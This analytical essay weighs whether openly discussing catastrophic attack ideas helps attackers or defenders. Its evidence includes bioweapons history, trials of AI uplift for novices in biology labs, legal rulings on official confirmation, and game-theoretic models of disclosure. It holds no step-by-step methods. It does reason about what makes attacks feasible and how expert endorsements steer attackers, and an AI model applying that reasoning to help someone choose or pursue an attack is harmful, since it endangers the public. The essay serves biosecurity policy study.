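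The contest is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Schneier did not ask for plots that would work. *Killer Ideas* (Seguin, 2007) quotes him on whether he had checked the science: "Feasibility is not required." The contest showed that people can easily invent plots that sound frightening, but an attacker needs one that works, and nobody counted how many of the entries would.

Some of the entries needed very little skill or equipment, and Schneier wondered why nobody had carried out attacks like these in the United States since 2001. His main answer was that recruiting and coordinating people is harder than we think, but only groups have that problem. The man who drove into the Christmas market in Nantes didn't need to recruit or coordinate anyone. The execution argument is therefore weakest for the simplest methods.

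The argument that execution holds attackers back is also easy to confuse with the older argument that attackers already know the ideas. In a comment on Schneier's status report, *Movie Plot Threat Contest*, a reader asked how Schneier could be sure he wasn't giving terrorists ideas. If execution is the obstacle, he doesn't need to be sure, because ideas that attackers can't use do no harm. But a year later Schneier used the older argument when he told Seguin that pretending attackers don't know about familiar dangers makes nobody safer.

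### What weapons programmes found hard

The history of biological weapons provides better evidence. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew on archives and on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She found that programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they invested.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation relies heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people cannot fully put into words. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives the example of a weapon that a Soviet institute designed and a distant factory had to produce. The factory received extensive instructions and samples, but production took five years. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site then took three more years.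 Some know-how belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up, so a group can't get all of it by hiring one expert. Secret programmes also tend to organise themselves in ways that avoid detection but make it harder for people to learn.

If a state weapons factory could not manage with the full instructions, a general description of a danger is a very long way from being enough. (The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did much better with public sources, but they only had to produce a design.)

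Groups without state backing have struggled too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, notorious for its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, had also spent years trying to make biological weapons. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) reported what former leaders of the cult said about these efforts in interviews and letters. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the study.

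According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult wanted to hasten the apocalypse. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and its senior members included a medical doctor and a man who had done doctoral work in virology. Yet its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. The cult had found the idea easily, when its leader, Shoko Asahara, asked his disciples to name the most potent poison and one of them did.

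Danzig said in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that this kind of work takes "a hands-on feel", and that the cult's chief biologist lacked it because he had trained in a different specialism. But the same group killed 20 people in two attacks with a chemical weapon. Execution can evidently be much harder with one method than another, even for people with the same money and leaders.

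Bleek finds the case only somewhat reassuring. He thinks the cult's bungling contributed as much to its failure as the inherent difficulty did, and later groups may be less inept. The cult also kept trying. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, have a 64% chance of at least one success. Aum's attempts probably weren't independent, since a group that lacks a skill tends to fail for the same reason each time, but a group that learned from its failures could do better than 64%.

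There are also very few cases to learn from. Bleek counts only one other known attempt of this kind by anyone outside a government programme, the contaminated letters posted in the United States in 2001. The letters killed five people, and the FBI concluded that an experienced government scientist had sent them. If the FBI was right, the need for hands-on knowledge didn't prevent the attack because the attacker already had it.

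Asahara concluded from the failures that Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological terrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that Washington was that crafty, but public talk about a method beyond attackers' reach could, without anyone intending it, draw them away from methods they could have managed. This helps only while the method stays out of reach, and a group that has spent years on it may be well placed to use it when it gets easier.

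This history also counts against the claim that the world is already saturated with dangerous biological information, and one critic of that claim cited Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work. If weapons programmes struggled even when they had a suitable organism, publicly available information has not made catastrophe easy to cause, so new information could still make things much worse.

A defender of the claim could answer that more information makes no difference because attackers already have plenty and lack the skill to use it. This answer is consistent, but it replaces the saturation argument with the execution argument. It also fails for any new idea that reduces the skill an attack requires.

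### When the idea is the hard part

Lewis responds to the execution argument by saying that, for some dangers, the key insight is harder than all the steps that follow it. Many people might be able to carry out such an attack, but hardly any of them would see that it was possible.

Suppose 1,000 people want to cause a particular catastrophe. To succeed, a person has to think of a method and then carry it out. Each has a 5% chance of thinking of the method on their own, and open discussion of it would reach all 1,000.

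| Chance that someone with the idea can carry it out | Expected successes without discussion | Expected successes with discussion | Added by discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.0095 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 |

Discussion multiplies the danger by 20 in both rows. In the first row, which is the situation Schneier has in mind, the danger is still small after discussion. Making execution 100 times easier also makes the danger that discussion adds 100 times larger, even though the idea is no more original. If 95% of the people would have thought of the method on their own, discussion would add only 0.05 even in the second row. So an advocate of openness can rely on execution being hard or on the idea being obvious, but at least one of these must hold quite strongly.

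Responsibility is hard to assign because each contribution looks small on its own. Compared with the first row, a writer who publishes the idea while execution is still hard adds 0.0095 expected successes. An engineer who makes execution 100 times easier while the idea is still obscure adds about 0.05. If both go ahead, they add almost 1, about 17 times the sum of their separate contributions.

Writers usually discuss a danger before an attacker tries to exploit it, so anyone who argues that the discussion is safe because attacks are hard to carry out is also predicting how long they will stay hard.

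### Trials of AI help in the laboratory

An AI model can explain a procedure at any hour and suggest why something went wrong, so it might provide some of the help that once required an experienced colleague. It is hard to tell from written tests whether a model gives uplift, an increase in someone's chance of causing harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials with human participants (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In one trial, 57 novices worked on biology problems at computers, and AI help made them about four times as accurate.

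Results from physical laboratories have been much weaker. The same comparison lists two small trials from 2025. One, by Anthropic, had eight participants and found no evidence that AI helped. The other had ten, and its results leaned towards AI helping, but it was too small to be conclusive.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on a set of practical tasks without a teacher. Half of them, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models of the time. In the internet-only group 6.6% completed the core tasks, compared with 5.2% in the AI group, which is not a significant difference.

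The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have had no effect on the likelihood of success or slightly reduced it, but an effect much above 2.6 looks unlikely for those models and novices. Both groups said YouTube helped them more than any single AI model did.

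Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) to predict the result. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. People who knew the subject therefore overestimated what novices could do, with or without AI. This supports Schneier's view that most of us underestimate how hard execution is.

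The trial gave weaker support to the theory that a lack of hands-on knowledge stops people. Experts had expected one of the basic techniques to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, and the researchers calculated that with so few successes they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

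For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. This joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND found that the models had often given wrong advice. Some participants who seemed to have failed because they lacked practical skill had been following a bad plan. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. This makes the participants' failures considerably less reassuring, because better models can correct bad advice much more easily than they can give someone practical skill.

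The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported more alarming results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help. Non-experts were also almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for one demanding procedure with AI as with the internet alone. These findings are compatible with Hong and colleagues' result, since some novices in both groups of that study succeeded, and someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out.

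Trials of newer models lag behind the models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices only had to plan on paper. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage. The best evidence on practical work therefore concerns models that are well over a year old.

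### What is left of the old reassurance

Hong and colleagues' trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, hide their work or combine the separate tasks into one project. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks combining the stages is one of the main reasons weapons programmes fail, so the trial did not test a large part of her case. The trial was harder in other ways, because participants had only eight weeks and four hours of training in how to use AI. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect, and recommends running them every six months.

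Scientists at SecureBio think that even before AI, people relied too much on attackers' inexperience to prevent attacks. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers both basic manual skills, which take days or weeks to learn, and the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They accept that the need for this judgement is a real barrier, but say that grouping it with basic skills makes the overall barrier look higher than it is.

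Jia and colleagues disagree with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mainly about which of these skills a dangerous project needs. She usually writes about complete weapons programmes, including production and delivery, whereas they ask whether one person could follow a laboratory procedure. Both could be right about their own subject. A speaker who says that execution is hard is therefore making a claim about a particular danger, and evidence about a different one may not apply.

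If AI makes execution 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the danger added by an idea also rises by about 40%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. Righetti, one of the researchers on the trial, had earlier estimated that thorough coaching by AI would increase the number of people with the ability elevenfold. The mid-2025 models gave novices far less help than that, but it would be rash to assume the same of later models.

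AI increases the danger that discussion adds by making attacks easier to carry out, but it can also reduce that danger by supplying the ideas itself. Suppose that in the two-step example AI made execution ten times easier and also raised the chance of an attacker thinking of the method alone from 5% to 50%. Discussion would then add about five times as much danger as before. For the two effects to cancel, AI would have to raise that chance to about 90%.

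Manual skill will also matter less if machines take over the manual work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can already do some of the computer-based design work on their own, and suggests that automation of the laboratory work may follow. Laboratory work has not been automated on any large scale. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory.

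Even a perfect trial with novices would leave out attackers who are capable but uninventive. They can already do the work, so evidence that beginners fail with or without AI has little bearing on them. If the FBI was right about who sent the 2001 anthrax letters, that case is a better guide to what someone with the right training can do alone.

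## What a credible source adds to an idea already in circulation

An attacker who has heard of a method and has the skill to use it may still never try it. They have probably heard of many others and can't tell which are worth the effort. The third premise of the argument for openness, that open discussion gives attackers nothing beyond the idea itself, doesn't account for this uncertainty.

But hearing a known idea again from a credible source can shorten what Bostrom calls the attacker's "vast search task". For example, if a country's experts talk mostly about one class of weapon, an adversary can infer that it is more promising than the others. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders get at concentrating on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary.

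Suppose a group has collected 200 ideas for attacks from public sources, and five of them would work for people with its skills. The group needs a month to find out whether an idea would work. If it takes the ideas in random order, it will need 33.5 months on average to find one that works, and it has a 27% chance of finding one within a year. Now suppose an expert names ten of the 200 as the most worrying, and two of those ten would work. If the group starts with those ten, it will need less than four months on average, even though the expert has given it no new ideas.

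Real attackers don't search like this. Skilled planners can dismiss most of a list at a glance, so a hint saves them less time. Others don't search at all and use whatever is in the news, so their choice depends heavily on which ideas people are talking about.

### What an endorsement can convey

An endorsement from a trusted or expert source can draw attention to an idea, provide evidence that it is feasible, show how it ranks against the alternatives, and prove that the target is afraid of it. A speaker can often do one of these without doing the others.

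Drawing attention to an idea requires the least from the speaker. A passing mention can put the idea in front of someone when they might act on it, and the speaker need not be an expert, although experts get more coverage. Bostrom warns separately that a vivid description can trigger mental processes that dry prose would not. Boyd quotes an attack scenario from an engineering magazine that opens "At 3 a.m. on a moonless night". A table could have conveyed the same weaknesses in the target.

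Evidence of feasibility matters most to people who already had the idea and dropped it. From a specialist's warning about a method, these people can infer that someone who understands the obstacles thinks an attacker could overcome them. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. A warning is weaker evidence than a demonstration, because experts also warn about things that turn out not to work.

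In 2009 Charles Gallaway, who ran the US office responsible for detecting smuggled nuclear material, cited a government study in telling Congress which way of bringing a nuclear weapon into the country would be hardest to stop. An organisation planning to smuggle one in had probably already thought of that route, along with several others, but Gallaway told it which one to prefer. Boyd finds the emphasis curious, since a defence would take a great deal of time and money and might never be possible.

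A source can also rank weapons by reassuring readers about one of them. Boyd describes a 2007 article in which three academics argued that one much-feared type of weapon would probably kill fewer than 100 people, while less familiar alternatives might kill ten times as many and be easier to use. They gave no instructions, but an attacker planning to use the familiar weapon could learn from the article that it was a poor choice.

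An attacker who only wants to kill gains little from proof that the target is afraid, but one who wants to frighten people or extract concessions may then need only a threat or a hoax. The argument that execution is the hard part doesn't apply to hoaxes, because they don't require carrying out an attack.

Some evidence suggests that terrorists read official assessments. In 2010 an al-Qaeda affiliate published an account of its attempted attack on two cargo aircraft. The account cited a report on cargo inspection by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The citation does not show that the report influenced the plan, because the group cited it only after the attempt.

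### How far a warning moves a reader

How much an endorsement changes an attacker's beliefs depends on how selective the speaker is. Suppose an attacker thinks an idea has a 10% chance of being workable, which is odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, the attacker should multiply those odds by the probability that the speaker would give this warning if the idea worked, divided by the probability that they would give it if it didn't.

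| Speaker | Chance of speaking up if the idea works | Chance of speaking up if it doesn't | Attacker's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official who warns about everything | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Commentator with little knowledge | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Careful expert | 60% | 6% | 53% |
| Insider confirming a fact | 99% | 0.1% | 99% |

A group that will fund only a method with at least an even chance of working would go ahead after hearing the careful expert, but not after hearing the commentator. The official who warns about everything doesn't change the estimate, though those warnings may still attract attention.

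A second careful expert who reached the same view independently would raise the estimate from 53% to 92%. A hundred people who only repeat the first expert would leave it at 53%. So how much a speaker adds to an idea that is "already out there" depends on who raised it earlier. If the earlier mentions came from novelists and anonymous forum users, the first expert to take the idea seriously adds a lot, even though every attacker may already have heard it.

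An attacker who was already 90% sure would rise only to 99% after hearing the same expert. The third premise is therefore nearly true of methods that everybody knows are effective. It is least true of ideas that many people have heard but few believe, which speakers can easily mistake for harmless because they are so familiar.

This assumes that attackers trust the speaker, and they may not. Shoko Asahara decided that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick. A government may lie about a method to frighten its enemies away from it or to waste their time on it, and a sensible enemy allows for that. An independent scientist has less reason to lie, so attackers may give a scientist's warning more weight than a minister's.

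Doubt can deter people, and Boyd cites evidence from car theft. A visible steering lock tends to send a thief to the next car. Lojack, a hidden transmitter that lets the police track a stolen car, reduced theft across whole areas because thieves knew that some cars had it but not which ones. Micah Lowenthal used the comparison in testimony to the US Senate, arguing that publicising the gaps in nuclear detection steers attackers towards them. Unlike the car thieves, an attacker with 200 untested ideas is unsure about the methods rather than the defences, but a credible source can remove either deterrent.

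### Official confirmation in law

American courts have had to decide whether to protect a secret that has already appeared in print. *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (Fourth Circuit, 1975) concerned a book by two former officials, Marchetti of the CIA and Marks of the State Department. The CIA first demanded 339 deletions and still insisted on 168. Marchetti, Marks and their publisher submitted five magazine articles to show that information in the book was already public.

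The federal appeals court held that classified information does not enter the public domain until the government officially discloses it. The judges reasoned that readers treat reports from uncertain sources as uncertain, but would believe an official in a position to know. A stranger who repeats a published report "lends no additional credence to it", but Marchetti and Marks would make it more credible.

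The court also worried that people would leak a secret and then use the leak to justify confirming it. Marks had declined five times to say whether he was the source for the articles. Experts on hypothetical dangers can do something similar without meaning to. A scientist might describe a danger to a journalist and later defend a paper by saying that the idea has already been in the newspapers, when the scientist may have been the only source for those reports.

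The Supreme Court considered what an insider's confirmation adds to public information in *United States v. Husayn, aka Zubaydah, et al.* (2022). Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to give evidence for a Polish criminal investigation into a secret prison where he says the agency held him. The European Court of Human Rights had already concluded that the prison was in Poland, but the Supreme Court allowed the government to block the request. It held that confirmation by an insider is "different in kind" from the conclusions of journalists or foreign judges, because it would leave almost no room for doubt.

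The CIA's director had argued that foreign intelligence services would stop trusting the agency if it broke its promises of secrecy. This harm, which concerned the court, differs somewhat from that of a public warning because it could happen even if no enemy learned anything. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, did not think the government had shown that acknowledging the prison would create a reasonable danger of additional harm, a position close to the argument for openness. The majority found the director's explanation reasonable and, as is usual in national security cases, did not probe it much further. The ruling is therefore only weak evidence of how large the effect of confirmation is, though it is good evidence that judges take that effect seriously.

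The two contractors also had first-hand knowledge from working in the programme, so they could settle where the prison was. A biologist who warns that somebody could misuse a technique is giving an opinion about a hypothetical attack, which leaves more room for doubt.

The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, applies the same reasoning in its instructions to staff. Its *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) forbids staff with access to classified information from commenting on secrets that have already appeared in print or online. A comment could confirm where the information is, that it is classified, or that it is technically accurate. Confirming the location directs attention to the information, confirming that it is classified shows that the government thinks it important, and confirming its accuracy is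 evidence of feasibility.

The policy shows how easily someone can endorse information. Staff may collect published articles on nuclear weapons, but not if every article in the collection contains secrets. They may not mark which section of an article is accurate. If a secret document turns up on an employee's computer, cleaning the machine may be counterproductive, because that also draws attention to the document.

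Even "no comment" can confirm a secret if staff use it selectively, so the department suggests telling everyone who asks about a classified subject that it does not comment on this type of information. Suppose people ask a physicist about 100 published designs, three of which would work. The physicist explains the flaws in 95 and declines to discuss the other five, which include the three that would work. A listener who had given each design a 3% chance of working should now give each of those five a 60% chance. If the physicist had declined to discuss any of the 100, the listener would have learned nothing about which ones work.

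People who want to warn the public can't follow this rule, because a warning is a comment. But they can still avoid the combination of debunking weak ideas in public and keeping quiet about strong ones.

The Department of Energy's *Title 10* regulations contain the same ban. Under them, the department will also consider declassifying information if an unauthorised disclosure of it is "sufficiently authoritative or credible". This provision supports the argument for openness in that one situation, because further confirmation adds little once a source that everybody believes has confirmed something.

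### When suppression confirms

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* asked the US Department of Energy to check an article for technical accuracy. Its writer, Howard Morland, had used public information and interviews with experts to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb is designed. The government sued to stop publication and won a preliminary injunction. A 1979 newspaper report, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, described this as the first time an American court had in effect censored the press. The government dropped the case only after another writer, provoked by it into civil disobedience, made similar information public.

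The physicist Hugh DeWitt blamed the Department of Energy for the attention Morland's article received. If the department had replied with its usual curt "no comment", he wrote at the time, the article would have "attracted little attention, and been quickly forgotten." By suing, the government revealed that it thought Morland had got something important right. *The United States vs. The Progressive* quotes an affidavit that advised against publication because the article "unnecessarily draws attention to an issue", but the lawsuit must have drawn much more attention to it.

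DeWitt was guessing about what would have happened without the lawsuit. Foreign weapons scientists, the readers who mattered most, might have noticed the article anyway and been able to check the physics themselves. An injunction against a whole article also doesn't reveal which parts are correct.

Censoring individual passages reveals which details the censor considers sensitive if the original is still available. In 2010 the Pentagon bought and destroyed 9,500 copies of *Operation Dark Heart*, a memoir by a former intelligence officer in Afghanistan, and a censored edition replaced it. But dozens of advance copies had already gone out, so anyone with both versions could compare them and see what had been removed. The publicity also took the censored edition to the top of Amazon's bestseller list.

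Bostrom expects that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea will infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into exploring it. This is a reason not to conspicuously suppress an idea that is already public, but a much weaker reason to publish it in the first place, because an adversary can't notice the absence of an article that nobody wrote.

### Cases from physics and biology

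In August 1945, the US government released the Smyth Report, an authoritative account of what the Americans had done to build the bomb, which could help Soviet scientists choose between possible routes. Readers already knew a bomb was feasible, because the US had just used two. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union had also thought of the bomb independently, and its Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee in April 1940.

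Soviet editors read the Smyth Report closely. The American physicist Arnold Kramish, who reviewed the Russian translation in 1948, noticed that they had compared more than one American edition and picked up the differences. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi weapons scientist who defected in 1994, recalled using the same material in Saddam Hussein's nuclear programme. He thought American officials would have "kicked themselves" had they known how valuable their reports would be.

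It is hard to say how much the Smyth Report contributed to the Soviet success, because the Soviet Union also had spies. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) mentions Alan Nunn May and Klaus Fuchs among the Western scientists who secretly passed nuclear information to the Soviets. But spies can be mistaken or working for the other side, so a public account from the American government may have helped the Soviets check what their spies reported. The Smyth Report also contained far more detail than open discussion does, and some of its value must have come from that detail.

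In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri credited al-Qaeda's enemies with the idea of making chemical and biological weapons and with repeatedly saying that this was feasible using simple, easily available materials. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that a 1997 television appearance by the US defence secretary, William Cohen, may have prompted the remark, but also reports that George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo. The programme that followed started with at most $4,000 and failed to recruit the scientists it needed, so the enemies' warnings seem to have influenced what al-Qaeda attempted without giving it a usable weapon.

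The two sides in the more recent horsepox case agree about more than one might expect. In January 2018 a team that included the virologist David Evans published an account of how it had made horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. Critics said the paper showed others how to make something much worse. Evans argued that the capability was already evident.

Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, concedes that the possibility of synthesizing horsepox was "hardly a secret to anyone familiar with synthetic biology", since other laboratories had already assembled far larger genomes. His criticism is that most other people who read about synthetic yeast would never connect it with dangerous viruses, and the news coverage of horsepox made the connection for them in detail.

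If Esvelt is right about what specialists knew, the paper gave them little more than a demonstration of something they already believed. But capable people outside the field could get the idea, proof that it worked and an expert's name from a single news story. The idea was "already evident" to specialists but not to these outsiders, so Evans's defence works only if specialists are the audience that matters.

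The case illustrates how an endorsement spreads, but it doesn't show that the endorsement did harm, since there is no public evidence that anyone has misused the work. The paper also went beyond open discussion by including the methods, but reporters covered it mainly because the team had made the virus. An essay saying that somebody could make it would probably have attracted much less coverage.

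Esvelt thinks outside experts could have suggested safer ways to get the same benefits if they had known of the plan. The team might have reported how well horsepox worked as a vaccine without mentioning where the virus came from. Other researchers could have learned as much about the technique from a virus of similar size with no especially deadly relative. Both suggestions would have removed most of the endorsement while keeping most of the scientific content.

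Esvelt also deliberately leaves out the citations for a passage about dangerous information online. He argues that each link to public material may seem nearly harmless, but together the links make dangerous details easy for anyone to find. His own article has a similar drawback, because in it an expert publicly states that potential pandemic viruses are now within reach of groups without state backing. He says this to argue for better safeguards, and it is hard to see how he could have made that argument otherwise.

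### Speakers nobody believes

Defenders may discount a warning from a speaker without credibility as much as attackers do. This is an objection to the idea that such a speaker can say anything because credibility is what makes a warning dangerous. In the example, an attacker who hears the commentator with little knowledge raises their estimate from 10% to 12%. A health minister who started from the same estimate does too, and is unlikely to pay for new defences because of two percentage points. On this view, a speaker can't reduce what attackers learn without reducing what defenders learn by as much.

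This is broadly right about evidence of feasibility, but attackers and defenders may need different amounts of evidence before they act. A government might reasonably spend money to prevent a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of being possible, while a group that can make only one attempt would want much better odds. A weak warning could therefore prompt the government to prepare without persuading the group to try.

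A source doesn't need credibility to draw attention to an idea. An unknown blogger can suggest one to a reader, who then looks into it and finds that it works. An attacker with no ideas needs only one, so they may be willing to follow up a doubtful suggestion. A government department that receives thousands of suggestions can't investigate each one, and will probably start with those from people it has heard of. A source without credibility may therefore help attackers more than defenders.

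An expert can use their credibility privately by taking the evidence to the health minister. The minister's estimate will then go to 53%, while that of an attacker who has seen only the blog stays at 12%. If the blogger writes to the minister privately, the letter may well go unanswered.

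## What defenders gain from hearing about an obvious danger

A health minister who believes a warning still gains nothing from it if the ministry already knew about the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe's point about redundant alarms could therefore apply to many cases where people defend discussing a danger on the grounds that it is obvious.

Suppose 90% of the people who might carry out an attack have already thought of it, and so have 90% of the people who could prevent it. A public warning can then inform only the remaining 10% of each group. If the shares were 50%, it could inform half of each. Making the idea more obvious to everybody reduces the harm and the benefit of disclosure by the same factor, so the decision matters less, but a harmful disclosure doesn't become a helpful one.

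An advocate of openness therefore needs some difference between the two sides that favours defenders, as there was with London milk. With terrorism, the difference may favour attackers. Governments employ people to think of attacks, while a capable but uninventive attacker may never have thought much about the subject. Such attackers could then learn a lot from a warning that adds very little to what officials already know.

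### A tie under ideal conditions

Computer scientists have long argued over whether publishing a program's source code, the text its programmers wrote, helps attackers or defenders more. Ross Anderson showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under idealised assumptions, publishing the code helps both equally.

The proof starts from the fact that software testers tend to find the easiest flaws first, so each further flaw takes longer to find. After t hours of testing, anyone still looking will find about K/t flaws per hour, where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. If K is 1, a program that has been tested for 10,000 hours should withstand roughly another 10,000 hours of attack before a flaw is found.

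Now suppose the maker hides the source code, which makes every flaw h times harder to find for both attackers and testers. The testers' t hours achieve only what t/h hours would have achieved with the code. After that testing, someone with the code would find the remaining flaws at a rate of K/(t/h), or hK/t. Attackers without the code work h times more slowly, so they find flaws at a rate of K/t, the same rate as before.

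Some people took this to mean that openness never matters. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, replied that whether openness matters depends on how far the real world departs from the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that there are many flaws, that they are independent, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one immediately.

Repairs are rarely immediate. IBM used to fix flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time somebody reported them, and customers often have good reason to delay installing a fix, which might bring down a system they rely on. Finding one flaw can also lead people to others. The processors that protect cash-machine PINs had existed for about 20 years with little attention from outside the payment industry. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, people soon found many more, which left the technology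 largely ineffective.

Anderson is more worried by the number of flaws. If a system had a million flaws, each so obscure that finding that particular one would take a billion hours, an attacker, who needs only one, would find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who worked for a million hours would find about 1,000 flaws, and would have only a 0.1% chance of having fixed the one the attacker finds.

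The claim that a list of dangers helps planners more than attackers is weaker when there are many ways to cause a catastrophe. If there are only a few, planners can block them all. If there are thousands, blocking one more makes little difference to safety, while an attacker may need only one good item from the list. Planners can instead build defences that work against many attacks at once, such as better intelligence or spare hospital capacity, but they don't need a published list to do that.

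### A race between two searches

*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) examines when a government should publish information that terrorists could use. It begins with general information, such as data on how a network runs, which somebody could analyse to find unnoticed weak points.

In their model, the government decides at the start how much information to release, and then both the government and the terrorists search for weaknesses. The more the government releases, the faster both find them. The government protects the weaknesses it finds, while the terrorists add theirs to a list of possible targets. Searching longer might turn up a better target, but it uses resources and gives the government time to protect more of the good ones. Eventually more searching is not worth it, and the terrorists attack the best target on their list.

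If the government's side is much faster, the terrorists do best to attack almost at once, and they seldom hit anything of high value. If the terrorists are much faster, any release makes matters worse. In between, release generally pays more the better society is at using the information compared with the terrorists. Shapiro and Siegel think society usually has a large advantage, because many academics and engineers can study what a government publishes, while most terrorist groups have few researchers or none. (They make an exception for large groups with a safe haven, such as al-Qaeda in Afghanistan in the 1990s.)

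The model more or less assumes that the government can protect a weakness once it finds it. For many catastrophic dangers, protecting a weakness takes much longer than finding it, and this changes the result. In an invented example, attackers find a certain weakness at a rate of 0.1 a year, defenders find it at a rate of 0.2 a year, and defenders need a year to repair it.

| Effect of releasing information | Chance that attackers find the weakness first | Chance that attackers find it before the repair is complete |
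|---|---|---|
| No release | 33% | 40% |
| Both sides search five times as fast | 33% | 60% |
| Attackers twice as fast, defenders ten times | 9% | 26% |
| Attackers ten times as fast, defenders twice | 71% | 89% |

In the second row, openness helps both searches equally, as in Anderson's proof, and the attackers are no more likely to find the weakness first. But they are much more likely to find it before it is repaired, because openness speeds up discovery without speeding up repair. Society's advantage in brainpower has to be large enough to make up for this, as it is in the third row.

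### Dangers that officials already know about

If a danger is obvious, both sides have already found it, and discussion can help only by getting somebody to do something about it. Shapiro and Siegel model this situation by extending a game from Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007). In Powell's game, a defender divides a limited budget among several sites, and the terrorists then attack where they expect to gain the most. Shapiro and Siegel also let the defender decide what to reveal about each site.

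Revealing a weakness makes it more likely that terrorists know about it, but may make an attack less likely to succeed. For a single site, the expected loss is

chance that terrorists know × chance that an attack succeeds × damage

Suppose terrorists are certain to know about a danger once information about it is released. If there was a 90% chance that they already knew, the release lowers the overall risk as long as the defences it prompts reduce informed terrorists' chance of success by more than 10%. If there was only a 20% chance, the reduction has to be more than 80%. "They already know" is therefore a good argument for disclosure only if defences improve in response, since a warning that nobody acts on does no good even if the terrorists already knew.

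When terrorists can choose among several sites, publicity about one can push them towards another that the government values more. Shapiro and Siegel also find that a government with more to spend on protection has more reason to release information, because the information helps it spend the money well. They assume that terrorists learn nothing from where the money goes.

Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) shows that extra spending on a weak site can reveal that it is weak. Unless weak sites are easier to improve than strong ones, a defender who wants to hide the weakness generally does best to spend as if there were no difference between them. Secrecy therefore leaves the weakest sites without the extra protection they need. If attackers already know which sites are weak, the defender can protect those sites openly.

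Shapiro and Siegel surveyed graduates of an American homeland-security programme to find out how officials decide. They wrote to 510 people and got answers from 186, most of whom worked in federal, state or local government.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Governments devote more resources to protection than in 2000 | 97% |
| Terrorist organisations know more about potential American targets | 79% |
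| Secrecy has increased since 2000 | 67% |
| The changes in secrecy have had no effect on safety, or a bad one | 60% |
| A backlash is "very likely" if terrorists attack a weakness the respondent had disclosed | 53% |
| The possibility of a backlash counts for "a lot" in such decisions | 40% |

In the model, more resources and better-informed terrorists both justify more openness, yet secrecy had grown. Shapiro and Siegel conclude that officials either aren't weighing the matter as they should under the model or are putting fear of blame ahead of security. The second explanation is easy to believe, because an official who discloses a weakness may be blamed for an attack on it but will get no credit for an attack that better defences prevented.

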